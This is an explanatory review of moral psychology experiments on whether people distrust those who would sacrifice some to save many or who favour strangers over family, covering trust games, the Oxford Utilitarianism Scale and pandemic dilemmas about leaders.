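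The second Chinese experiment divided 346 people between the push and a version in which a switch drops the man onto the tracks. People sent less to the partner who favoured the sacrifice in both versions, but the difference was larger for the push. The published test statistics allow a rough estimate of how often a randomly chosen person who met the refuser sent more than a randomly chosen person who met the other partner. Counting ties as half, this happened in about 81% of pairs in the push version and about 61% in the switch version. If the partner's choice made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

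This is hard to explain by the use of the man as a means alone, because his body stops the trolley in both versions. Bodily force evidently adds considerably to the distrust. The paper connects this to the psychologist Joshua Greene's idea that the mind has an automatic alarm for planned violence, which a push sets off more strongly than a switch does. But some distrust remained when nobody touched the man, as it had in the American trapdoor experiment, so physical violence can't be the whole explanation either.

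Later studies have also found the footbridge penalty, including the pilot study for *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023). In that pilot, the penalty reversed when the question was whether to flood a small town to save a larger one.

### Ratings and money

The gap in ratings is usually much larger than the gap in money. The table gives the effect sizes from the 2016 experiments that report both. Positive numbers favour the stranger who refused the sacrifice.

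| Experiment (Everett and colleagues) | Participants | Morality rating | Trust rating | Money sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, both strangers, imaginary money | 219 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| Trapdoor, both strangers, imaginary money | 101 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Footbridge, one stranger, real money | 377 | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Switch, one stranger, real money | 363 | 0.23 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

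If scores in the paid footbridge game followed a bell curve, the average stranger who refused to push would be rated as more trustworthy than about 81% of those who would push. That same stranger would be entrusted with more money than only about 62% of them.

Some of this difference arises because *d* measures a gap relative to how much individual amounts vary. People send very different amounts for reasons unrelated to the stranger, such as generosity or a dislike of risk, so even a substantial gap in cents can give a modest *d*. In the 144-person experiment, the stranger who would push received a third less money, which corresponded to a *d* of 0.46.

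The two measures also require different judgments. Someone who rates a stranger's morality right after reading the stranger's view on killing is close to rating the view itself. To decide how much money to send, a participant has to guess whether the stranger will share a few cents, and an opinion about trolleys is only weak evidence of that. In the soldier experiment, the strangers trusted with more money were not the ones rated more moral, which suggests that participants can separate the two judgments.

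The Chinese result looks like an exception. The gap of 3.16 tokens (*d* of about 1.05) is as large as the typical gap in ratings. But participants received a flat payment of 1 yuan, and the paper mentions no cash value for the tokens, so sending fewer may have been more a way to express an opinion than to protect money. Participants had also just played the same game without knowing anything about their partner, which could have drawn their attention to the new information.

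The early estimate of 0.46 for real money is probably too high. The footbridge half of the 740-person experiment repeated the same procedure with more than twice as many people and gave 0.31, and the 2018 experiment that combined the footbridge with a vaccine story gave 0.23.

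## Whether the dilemma results hold elsewhere and predict conduct

In the footbridge dilemma, a stranger who would push the man both endorses a killing and disagrees with most participants. To tell which of these reduces trust in the stranger, researchers need a dilemma in which most people favour the sacrifice.

Bostyn and colleagues wrote a dilemma for their main study in 2023, which followed the pilot with the footbridge and the flooded town. Readers imagine being a doctor at a military hospital near a front line. After an explosion, gas is leaking into a room of injured patients whom nobody can evacuate. Ventilation would save them but blow the gas into a place where a single soldier is on guard.

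The researchers varied five details, with two settings each, which made 32 versions. The gas was either lethal or excruciatingly painful for at least a week, and it threatened either three patients or ten. Either a bomb had caused the explosion or the doctor had caused it by accident. The doctor had to press a button either to set off an alarm or to shut off one that was already running. The alarm either started the ventilation directly or prompted the unsuspecting soldier to start it from the room that would then fill with gas.

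The 930 people in the final sample each played nine trust games. They had 10 credits in each game, and any credits they sent to their partner were tripled. They knew nothing about their first partner. In each of the other eight games, they read one version of the dilemma and their partner's answer, which favoured the sacrifice four times and opposed it four times. After deciding how much to send, they said what they themselves would do in the dilemma.

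Participants trusted partners who shared their answer more than they trusted the unknown partner, and they trusted the unknown partner more than partners who disagreed with them. In the researchers' regression, participants who favoured the sacrifice sent 2.66 credits more to a partner who also favoured it than to one who opposed it. Participants who opposed the sacrifice sent 1.49 credits more to a partner who also opposed it than to one who favoured it. Since most people favoured the sacrifice, partners who did so received more money overall, the reverse of the footbridge result.

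These figures show roughly how much agreement matters. Let *A* be the credits a partner gains by agreeing with the participant, and *U* the credits a partner gains by favouring the sacrifice. Then *U* + *A* = 2.66 and *U* − *A* = −1.49, so *A* is about 2.1 and *U* about 0.6. In this dilemma, partners who favoured the sacrifice suffered no trust penalty even after allowing for agreement. However, the 0.6 may arise because participants on the majority side held their view more firmly, not because people like partners who would sacrifice the soldier.

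Whether the doctor used the soldier as a means made no detectable difference to trust. This conflicts with Everett and colleagues' "mere means" explanation of the footbridge penalty. But the hospital story involves a weaker kind of use. The doctor needs the soldier to throw a switch, and the soldier's injury or death does not help the patients, whereas the footbridge plan works only if the trolley hits the man.

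The analysis may also understate the effect, because it compared versions of the dilemma while holding participants' own answers constant. If a detail makes more people oppose the sacrifice, it will also lower their trust in partners who favour it, but the analysis attributes that drop to disagreement with the partner rather than to the detail. Bostyn and colleagues acknowledge this problem and found signs of it when they looked at whether the sacrifice required an action.

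In nearly all the earlier dilemmas, the consequentialist acts and the other person does nothing. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of a leading theory of moral judgment, objects to labelling "do something" answers utilitarian and "do nothing" answers deontological. In the hospital study, however, refusing the sacrifice sometimes meant pressing the button. People who refused by pressing it were trusted slightly less, but only in an analysis that included participants who had failed the researchers' checks.

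The number of patients had the largest effect of the five details, but it was small. Among participants who favoured the sacrifice, a partner who agreed had an advantage of 2.9 credits when ten patients were in danger and 2.4 when three were. When the gas was lethal, participants trusted partners who favoured the sacrifice slightly more. The researchers had thought lethal gas might lower trust, because nobody can compensate a dead victim. Whether the doctor had caused the explosion made no difference.

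### How far agreement explains the penalty

The hospital study has some weaknesses. All 32 versions use the same basic story. The researchers recruited 1,400 people and excluded 470, mostly for failing a comprehension question they later thought confusing. Including everyone hardly changed the results, however. The researchers calculated participants' bonuses from the first game alone, so no money depended on the eight games that mattered. Because participants gave their own answers last, some may have sided with a partner they had just decided to trust, which would exaggerate the agreement effect.

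Earlier studies often did not find that participants' own views of a sacrifice affected whom they trusted. In 2017, Bostyn and Roets controlled for participants' general attitude to sacrifices rather than their answer to the dilemma they were judging. Everett and colleagues did ask for that answer in 2016, and found the effect in one experiment but not in several others. In their 2018 paper, it appeared in all three experiments with sacrificial dilemmas. People who favoured a sacrifice trusted others who favoured it, but participants still trusted consequentialists less on average after the researchers controlled for participants' own views.

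Bostyn and colleagues reanalysed their 272-person pilot and found the agreement effect in both the footbridge and flood dilemmas. They also suggest that the effect could explain why people trusted the stranger who would kill the trapped soldier at the soldier's request, since most participants thought that killing was right. On this reading, the soldier's consent matters mainly because it changes whether participants themselves think the killing is right.

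Agreement is probably the larger influence in many dilemmas, but it doesn't fully explain the footbridge and switch results. A strong agreement effect plus a smaller effect that varies with the story best fits all these experiments. The smaller effect counts against the consequentialist in the footbridge case, is close to zero in the switch case, and may favour the consequentialist in the hospital case.

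Bostyn and colleagues conclude that policymakers who follow majority opinion will probably escape the penalty. If they are right, speakers have the most to lose when they argue for a sacrifice that most of their audience rejects. But this conclusion extrapolates a long way from people sending credits to strangers, and a study of trust in leaders across 22 countries offers a more realistic test.

### Whether the distrust is accurate

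Widespread distrust could still be mistaken, so Capraro and colleagues also observed the people being judged in their trapdoor experiments. They asked 72 participants whether they would drop the man through the trapdoor, then had them play the trust game as receivers, each with 60 cents to divide. Those who would drop him and those who would not both returned about a third (33.2% and 34.4% on average), roughly what the sender had given up.

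A sample of 72 can't rule out a modest difference. If one group had been more trustworthy by *d* = 0.3, an experiment of this size would have detected it only about one time in four. Capraro and colleagues also ran a Bayesian test, which started from even odds and put the probability of no difference at 92%. But that test compares no difference with a wide range of possible differences, including large ones, so its result is weak evidence against a small one.

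A second experiment measured generosity with the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Among 146 people with 20 cents to divide, those who refused the sacrifice gave away 22% on average and those who accepted it gave 24%. Another 695 people guessed what one of these players had given, and won 20 cents if they were right. They guessed 30% for players who had refused and 24% for those who had accepted. So observers judged the consequentialists correctly but overestimated the generosity of those who refused.

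This result also needs some caution, because the paper's significance test for the gap in guesses repeats figures from the trust game, apparently by mistake. The test of whether expectations and conduct diverged narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.081). Still, the two experiments agree, and a pilot with a third cooperation game also found no difference in conduct. The main exception is Bostyn and Roets's hypothetical public goods game, in which refusers cooperated more.

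The theory of partner choice works only if refusing sacrifices correctly signals a better partner at least some of the time. Capraro and colleagues point out that if refusers made no better partners, others would eventually learn this and stop favouring them. They suggest that refusers may be more loyal to members of their own group, who are absent from games between anonymous strangers, but their experiments did not test this.

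Research on personality gives the distrust some support. In 2011 the psychologists Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro reported that antisocial traits predict utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) concluded that these answers do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good. Someone may approve of the push because the thought of it doesn't upset them, without caring especially about the five workers.

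The links are weak, however. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave 208 students ten hypothetical dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. Approval of sacrifices correlated at 0.24 with psychopathy and −0.14 with concern for others' feelings. The psychopathy scale measures antisocial attitudes in ordinary people, with items such as "I am not concerned about the losers", and a high score is not a diagnosis. If scores followed a bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of students, the one with the higher psychopathy score would be more favourable to sacrifices about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

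Approval of sacrifices had almost the same correlation (0.23) with enjoying hard thinking. An observer who hears only that a stranger would push the man therefore has about as much reason to think the stranger is reflective as callous. Personality is also only indirect evidence of what the observer wants to know, whether the stranger will keep the money, and the direct evidence from the games shows no difference in that behavior.

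### Hypothetical answers and real choices

Answers to moral dilemmas help predict conduct only if people do what they say they would. To test this, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets invited the same students to a laboratory a week or two after the questionnaire, and 192 completed the experiment. Each student saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shock when the time ran out, and another experimenter explained the deception.

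Only 16% of the students let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34% of 83 other students who imagined the situation and said what they would do. The researchers suggest this may be because people answer hypothetical questions partly to look virtuous. That would fit the idea that refusing to harm attracts partners, but it would also make a stated refusal a less reliable sign of what someone will do.

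Students who approved of sacrifices in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined case (odds ratio 2.14). In the laboratory the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant (1.35), although students who approved of sacrifices pressed sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable. Neither psychopathy nor empathy predicted who pressed. The researchers took this to suggest that those who pressed were moved by real concern for the greater good. But only about 30 students refused, so there was little variation for any questionnaire to predict.

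The experiment drew four published critiques. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two relationships differ. They compared the relationships directly and found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small for this comparison, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

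Plunkett and Greene subtracted each student's approval of refusing from their approval of sacrificing and found a borderline link between this score and the real choice. Bostyn and Roets objected that the score discards information, because someone who strongly approves of both options gets the same score as someone who approves of neither.

Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, noted that they had already compared imagined and real choices, including in a study where participants' decisions changed how a charity distributed meals to children. They also objected to the deception, which they thought might have made students suspicious. On average, the students put the chance that the shocks were fake at 55%, but only 12 were certain, most were very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

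The fourth critique bears most directly on the trust penalty. According to Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), hypothetical dilemmas are worth studying whatever they reveal about behaviour. People rarely have to make such choices themselves, but they do judge those who make them. A speaker's answer to the footbridge dilemma can change how much an audience trusts the speaker, even if it poorly predicts what the speaker would do.

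Later experiments put people at risk instead of mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), by Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a real electric shock or redirect it to a third person. To redirect the shock, the participant had to walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder. The paper reports that participants' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices. Bostyn's article for a general audience, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, called the connection "only very modest".

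Participants then watched the shocks and made the choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. Bostyn reports that someone's first decision did not predict the second, made minutes later. A stranger's answer to a trolley dilemma is therefore unlikely to be a good guide to what that stranger would do. Many participants also gave reasons that fit neither moral theory. One felt that the pair at least had each other, and another did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim.

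Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four or five years earlier. This time the tracks held bags of money, each worth a $1 bonus to another participant, and pulling a lever sent the trolley to the side track. People whose old answers had always saved the most lives were 13 percentage points more likely to save the most bonuses in every scenario.

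But some of those scenarios had an empty track, so nobody had to lose anything. In scenarios where every option destroyed somebody's bonus, the gap was only 7 points and not significant by the usual two-sided test. Nearly nine in ten participants always chose the smaller loss in these scenarios, so there was again little variation to predict.

Participants who scored higher on dark personality traits such as psychopathy and sadism were somewhat more likely to choose the smaller loss when both tracks held money, but no more likely to pull the lever when that would destroy more bonuses. Dickinson also cites a 2019 experiment he ran with David Masclet, in which trolley answers did predict antisocial choices with real money. However, the questions in that experiment included cases where pulling the lever kills more people than it saves, and a consequentialist would not pull it in those cases.

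None of these real-stakes dilemmas let the decision-maker profit, whereas in the trust game a receiver can keep everything. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) did offer a profit in *What we say and what we do*, and found that people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the money and the pain were real than when both were imaginary. Someone worried about being cheated has more reason to care about this difference between real and imagined choices than about who would redirect a shock.

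### Small sums, strangers and a famous puzzle

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, worry that sacrificial dilemmas may not resemble everyday moral situations or engage the same mental processes, and that participants may not take them seriously. If so, the results may not hold in other settings.

The size of the stakes may matter. Capraro and colleagues defend their 20-cent stakes by citing research in which moderately larger sums changed neither generosity nor trustworthiness, but some studies suggest that both decline when the sums are very large. Capraro and colleagues raise the possibility that this decline occurs mainly among consequentialists, who would then deserve some of the distrust when the stakes are highest. This would fit Hoffman and colleagues' envelope model, in which calculation is dangerous only when the temptation is large. Experiments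 with a few cents at stake cannot test whether consequentialists become less trustworthy when the sums are very large.

The games also pair people with strangers they will never meet again. A single moral opinion might matter less when people judge a colleague or a public figure, because they also have years of conduct to consider. It might matter more if it changes how they interpret everything that person does. One-off games can't show which effect is stronger.

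Finally, many participants already know the trolley case from ethics classes, internet jokes or the television series *The Good Place*. They may have a settled answer, or may take a stranger's answer as a position on a well-known puzzle rather than a sign of what the stranger would do. The hospital dilemma is less familiar, which is one reason to take its different result seriously.

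## Harming some for the many versus helping everyone equally

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the consequentialist is someone willing to harm or kill. But utilitarians also disagree with most people about whom to help. If everyone's welfare counts equally, a grandmother has no special reason to spend $500 on her grandson's car when the same money would vaccinate children abroad. Giving the money away doesn't involve harming anyone, but her grandson may wonder how far he can rely on her.

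*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two parts of utilitarian thinking. Instrumental harm means harming some people to benefit a greater number. Impartial beneficence means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, with no preference for family, friends or compatriots.

Antisocial people tend to approve of sacrifices in moral dilemmas, even though utilitarianism asks people to care about everybody. "Beyond Sacrificial Harm" (Kahane et al., 2018) explains this by arguing that the dilemmas measure only attitudes to instrumental harm, meaning harm done to some people in order to help more. Someone untroubled by the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others may have no interest in helping strangers, and someone who gives away a third of their income may refuse to push. The donor isn't being inconsistent, because a person can aim at everyone's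 good and still rule out killing or lying to achieve it, although a strict utilitarian can't.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

To measure the two attitudes, Kahane and colleagues collected 94 statements from the literature on utilitarianism and asked 11 philosophers to review them. They then gave a revised list of 77 statements to 960 people online and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. The resulting Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, such as the statement that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as the statement that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

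Statements about lying and breaking promises formed a separate group. The researchers left them out, partly because few people of any moral outlook think that lying is always wrong. The scale therefore doesn't measure whether someone would deceive others for a good cause, which matters a good deal in deciding whether to believe them.

Among the 960 people, scores on the two parts were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), and in a second sample of 282 the correlation was only 0.14. In the second sample, the two attitudes also correlated with different traits. People who accepted instrumental harm scored higher on psychopathy (0.30) and lower on concern for others' feelings (−0.16). People who favoured impartial beneficence scored higher on that concern (0.33), said they would give more of a bonus to charity (0.40) and were slightly more religious (0.15). *Instrumental Harm and Impartial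 Beneficence Distinctively Frame Cognitive Representations* (Zoh, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a separation in brain scans of 68 people. People with similar attitudes to instrumental harm processed moral choices in similar ways, and so did people with similar attitudes to impartial beneficence, but in different brain regions.

Kahane and colleagues classed 117 of the 282 people as high on impartial beneficence. Of those, 50 (43%) were also high on instrumental harm, compared with 47 (28%) of the other 165. An observer who hears that someone cares equally about all humanity therefore has a little more reason to expect a willingness to harm, but that expectation would still be wrong more often than right.

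The observer could more accurately infer a moral philosopher's view on one part from their view on the other. Among 81 graduate students and academics in the field, the correlation between the two parts was 0.75. People who have worked out a theory of ethics evidently tend to accept both parts or reject both. The correlation is probably lower among philosophers in general, because the researchers deliberately recruited from institutes that lean towards utilitarianism and others that lean against it, which left fewer people in the middle.

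The scale also measures something slightly different from neglecting one's family. Three of its five statements on impartial beneficence are about giving up something of one's own, such as a kidney, and only one is about favouring people close to oneself. A high scorer might be very generous with their own money and still put their mother first.

### Putting strangers before family

The 2018 paper by Everett and colleagues examined how people judge both harming some for the many and helping everyone equally, in four experiments with 2,086 participants. Besides sacrificial dilemmas, the experiments used stories in which someone can help either one relative or a larger number of strangers. In one story, Amy can give $500 to her grandson for his car or to a charity that provides polio vaccinations. In the other, she can spend time with her mother or volunteer to build houses. The consequentialist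 stranger whom participants judged said that more happiness for more people mattered more than any duties to the relative.

In the second experiment (953 participants), participants rated the stranger who would sacrifice someone as much less moral than the one who would not, but sent them only slightly less money. They rated the stranger who put charity or volunteering before family as no less moral than the one who put family first, and sent them about the same amount (18.6 cents on average, compared with 18.5). But they thought the stranger who put charity or volunteering first was much less loyal and would make a worse friend and spouse.

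The table gives the effect sizes for all four experiments. Positive numbers favour the person who refused the sacrifice or put family first.

| Rating | Sacrifice, exp. 2 | Sacrifice, exp. 3 | Sacrifice, exp. 4 | Family, exp. 1 | Family, exp. 2 | Family, exp. 3 | Family, exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 1.04 | 1.49 | 0.74 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 1.01 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.61 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
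| As a friend | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| As a boss | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| As a political leader | 0.22 | 0.49 | −0.13 | −0.42 | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.16 |

Disagreement alone can't easily explain this pattern. In the second experiment, 69% of participants rejected the sacrifice and 70% thought Amy should help her relative, so about the same share disagreed with the consequentialist in both kinds of story. Yet participants judged the consequentialist less moral only when that person accepted killing. However, they may have disagreed more strongly about killing than about how to spend $500.

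The trust game is also a poor test of whether people worry about not being favoured. The participant and the person receiving the money are strangers, so they have no friendship to betray, and a receiver who treats strangers as well as family should be a good person to send money to. Participants seem to have recognised this, since they expected the stranger who put charity or volunteering first to return 38%, and the one who put family first to return 33%. But they didn't send the more impartial stranger any more money. Everett and colleagues suggest that self-interest and a dislike of impartial partners may have cancelled out.

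The third experiment, with 485 participants, replaced the trust game with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so cooperating is risky unless you expect the other player to do the same. In the story about testing a vaccine on people, 73% of participants cooperated with a partner who refused the sacrifice and 57% with one who accepted it. In the story about the grandson, cooperation was almost identical, at 71% and 72%, although 62% said they would rather play with someone who put the grandson first.

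Neither game shows conclusively that endorsing sacrifice reduces trust in a partner more than endorsing impartiality does. When Everett and colleagues compared the two effects directly, the difference narrowly missed significance in both the trust game (*p* = 0.052) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (*p* = 0.061). The contrast in morality ratings is much clearer.

The fourth experiment, with 456 participants, corrected a flaw in the earlier wording. The stranger who refused a sacrifice had acknowledged the case for it, while the one who accepted it had not acknowledged any duty against it. This time neither acknowledged the other side. The morality gap in the vaccine story fell from 1.49 in the third experiment to 0.74, so the wording may have produced a good part of the earlier gap. But fewer participants opposed the sacrifice (59%, down from 68%), which could also have narrowed the gap.

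In the grandson story, by contrast, there was a small morality gap (*d* = 0.29). The stranger who favoured the charity now said only that it was most important to bring about the most happiness for the most people, without mentioning the grandson's claim. People may be less forgiving of impartiality when somebody states it as a bare principle. The gap could also be a chance result, since it was only just significant.

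Participants in the fourth experiment also rated the strangers' motives. They rated the stranger who would sacrifice people for a vaccine as far more strategic than the one who refused (5.38 against 2.43 out of 7), and no more altruistic. They rated the stranger who would give to charity as more altruistic than the one who would help the grandson (5.18 against 4.08) and not significantly more strategic, but still thought the donor would make a worse friend.

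The advantage of impartial people as political leaders is less certain. It appeared in the first two experiments but not in the last two, which used only the story about the money. A preference for impartial leaders would make sense, because a leader who favours relatives is corrupt. Researchers have since tested for this preference in 22 countries.

### When impartiality breaks an obligation

Other research has found that choosing a stranger over a relative does make someone seem less moral. In the first three of the four studies in *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (Hughes, 2017), participants rated people who acted impartially as less moral than people who favoured someone close to them. Hughes traced this to doubts about the impartial person's empathy and compassion.

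McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, used more everyday stories. John sees two people moving into flats down the hall, a stranger and a cousin he hasn't spoken to in years, and helps one of them with her furniture. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated his trustworthiness at 5.37 if he helped the cousin and 4.81 if he helped the stranger. When only one person was moving in, they gave him slightly more credit for helping a stranger than for helping a cousin. People evidently object to kindness to strangers only when a relative misses out because of it. Even then, they judged John to be above neutral, and better than someone who ignored his cousin and played video games.

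The preference for family reversed when a person's job required fairness. McManus and colleagues described a professor who gets emails from two students asking to meet about graduate school, one of them her cousin's daughter. Participants thought the professor was more moral, more trustworthy and better at fulfilling her obligations if she met the student she didn't know instead of her relative. So people seem to consider what someone owes to whom, and a person who passes over a relative can gain trust if others are entitled to equal treatment.

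This may help to explain why Everett and colleagues usually found no drop in moral ratings. John gives no reason for choosing the stranger over his other neighbour, who needs the same help, whereas a stranger who thinks Amy should donate her money points out that it would help more people. In his fourth study, Hughes found that people accept a broken obligation to someone close if the justification is strong enough.

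However, people don't always accept a greater benefit as sufficient justification. *Biased Benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2021) examined choices in which helping socially distant people did more good but left closer people without help. Participants judged this less morally acceptable than helping the closer people. They also thought worse of the helper's relationships, and in turn cooperated less with the helper. The final study found the same effect on acceptability when everyone was equally far away in miles, so social distance explained the effect. It is therefore unclear whether people who put distant others first lose only friends, as in Everett and colleagues' games, or cooperation too.

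Impartial people's close relationships don't seem to suffer much. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* (2024), studied 59 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 71 people who had not, and the person closest to each. Participants chose how to divide money between people they had named, such as $145 for their closest friend or $75 each for that friend and a distant acquaintance. One choice, picked at random, paid out a tenth of the stated amount. Kidney donors were more likely to split the money, leaving their friend with less. Yet the researchers found no significant link between this impartiality and relationship quality.

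The donors' closest friends and relatives were also more impartial than other people's, so they may not have minded the donors' impartiality. People who did mind might have drifted away earlier or declined to take part in the study. The result is reassuring for someone who already has impartial friends, but it is weak evidence of how a new acquaintance would feel.

### Donors who calculate

People can also react badly to a donor who hasn't neglected anyone. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies comparing donors who think about how much good each dollar does with donors who empathise with the recipients. Participants saw donors who thought about cost-effectiveness as less moral and less desirable as partners. People also anticipated this judgment. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more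 likely to give to causes that aroused more empathy but did less good per dollar.

Montealegre and colleagues compared calculation with empathy, so the calculating donors may have been judged less favourably because the empathic donors seemed warmer. This could explain the apparent conflict with Engeler and Raihani's finding that helpers lost no significant amount of trust by checking how much good their help would do. Someone who obviously cares about the recipients and also checks the figures might be judged more favourably than either kind of donor.

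The Astral Codex Ten post *Less Utilitarian Than Thou* connects calculating and distrust differently. It suggests that "people are repulsed by the idea of calculating things about morality" and then explain their discomfort by saying that utilitarians would do evil for the greater good. If so, a donor who compares charities on a spreadsheet could attract the suspicion deserved by someone who would push the man.

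The evidence for this is thin. Montealegre and colleagues' results show that calculating can make people think less of a donor, but not that people expect the donor to hurt anyone. Everett and colleagues' results count against a strong version of the idea. If participants had thought the stranger who favoured the vaccination charity might kill someone, they should have rated that stranger much less moral, and in the second and third experiments they did not. But that stranger talked about happiness and duties, and didn't present a calculation of lives saved per dollar.

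### Someone known for both

The fear of being used is different from the fear of not being favoured. Addressing the first requires knowing what a person would never do to anyone, while addressing the second requires knowing what they would do for a friend. If someone is known for caring about distant strangers, their friends have a reason to ask what they can count on, but that alone gives nobody a reason to fear being sacrificed.

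The philosopher Peter Singer is a useful test case because he is known for both parts of utilitarianism. He argues that people in rich countries should give much more to strangers, and McManus and colleagues report that he donates 40% of his income. He also defends killing severely disabled newborns in some circumstances. Kahane and colleagues recount that in March 2017 disability activists stopped him from addressing a student club in Canada over the internet. The club promoted effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find how best to help others, and Singer's arguments for giving had inspired its founding.

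The activists were angry about Singer's views on infanticide, not his donations, which fits the idea that the two worries are separate. But his generosity didn't prevent the protest, which stopped a talk to a club devoted to charity. People who think a speaker regards lives like theirs as expendable may hardly care what the speaker has come to talk about. This is only one incident, and the protesters had an unusually direct reason to object, so it can't show how a general audience weighs the two sides of his reputation.

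Singer also defends both positions with the same theory. Anyone who hears him argue that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, and that only consequences count, can infer what he would say about sacrificing someone. People can't make the same inference about someone who gives a kidney to a stranger without offering a theory.

In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to compare 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the general public. Both groups of altruists endorsed impartial beneficence more than the public did. The effective altruists also endorsed instrumental harm more than either of the other groups, and put less weight on family loyalty. The organ donors put more weight than the others on loyalty to their groups.

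Going by these averages, it would be a mistake to suspect an organ donor of being willing to harm people for the greater good. Suspecting an effective altruist would have some basis, although the scale measures agreement with statements rather than conduct, and many effective altruists may reject instrumental harm. In both cases, the listener needs to learn what the person rules out. The person can answer this by saying that everyone matters equally and some things must not be done to anyone, or by saying that only the total matters, in which case listeners may reasonably be wary. Everett and colleagues' experiments can't show how much difference such a statement makes, because each stranger answered a single dilemma and participants never learned what the keen donor thought about killing.

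Singer did not always put strangers first. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments justified, and remarked that "it is different when it's your mother". This might reassure a friend who wondered whether Singer would stand by them, but the activists would have no reason to be reassured, since caring for his mother didn't change his view about which babies it is permissible to kill.

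## Trust in leaders and advisers who weigh lives

Officials sometimes have to choose between harming a few people and failing many, and they usually have to defend the choice in public. Governments around the world faced such choices during the COVID-19 pandemic. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, provoked outrage by suggesting that grandparents might be "willing to take a chance" with their lives to make their grandchildren better off. Italian leaders drew fierce criticism for suggesting that scarce ventilators go to young, healthy patients first.

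In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) report an experiment with 23,929 people in 22 countries. The researchers predicted that leaders would lose trust by endorsing instrumental harm and gain it by endorsing impartial beneficence. A journal accepted these predictions and the study's methods before data collection began.

### Five pandemic dilemmas

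The researchers based five dilemmas on real debates. The first three in the table concern instrumental harm, and the last two concern impartial beneficence.

| Dilemma | Utilitarian argument | Opposing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to stay in lockdown | COVID deaths aren't the only thing that counts, and long restrictions will do more damage to overall well-being | Leaders must protect their citizens and can't sacrifice the most vulnerable for the greater good |
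| Who gets ventilators | Patients with the best chance of a long and healthy life should come first | Everyone has the same right to treatment, and it isn't for leaders to choose who lives |
| Whether to make tracing devices compulsory | Controlling the pandemic sometimes means giving up privacy | Everyone has a right to privacy, whatever the pandemic requires |
| Where to send medicine made at home | The virus affects all humans equally, so treatment should go where it does the most good | A country may use its own resources for its own citizens first |
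| Where to send protective equipment made at home | Equipment should go where it does the most good | A country has a duty to protect its own citizens first |

Of the three dilemmas about harm, only the one about ventilators requires a direct choice between some people's lives and others'. But the differences between the dilemmas help rule out other explanations. The utilitarian would loosen restrictions in the lockdown dilemma and tighten them in the tracing dilemma, so a general preference for permissive leaders can't explain why the utilitarian loses trust in both.

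Participants first gave their own opinion of each policy. In the rating task, they imagined that the mayor of a major city in their region had made one of the two arguments. They rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy the mayor was and how likely they would be to trust the mayor's advice on other issues. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

In the voting task, participants chose who would look after $87.89 that a hundred Americans had earlier donated to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. They learned that one candidate agreed with the utilitarian argument in a dilemma and the other with the opposing argument. The winner could pass all the money to UNICEF or keep any part of it, and the researchers carried out the winner's decision with real money. Each participant saw one kind of dilemma when rating mayors and the other kind when voting.

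| Kind of dilemma | Trust in the utilitarian | Trust in the opponent | Votes for the utilitarian | Votes after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 | 28% | 21% |
| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 | 60% | 50% |

Accepting harm lowered a mayor's trust rating by 1.60 points, about three times as much as favouring impartial aid raised it (0.53 points). These ratings and the last column of votes are adjusted for participants' demographics and their own views of the policy.

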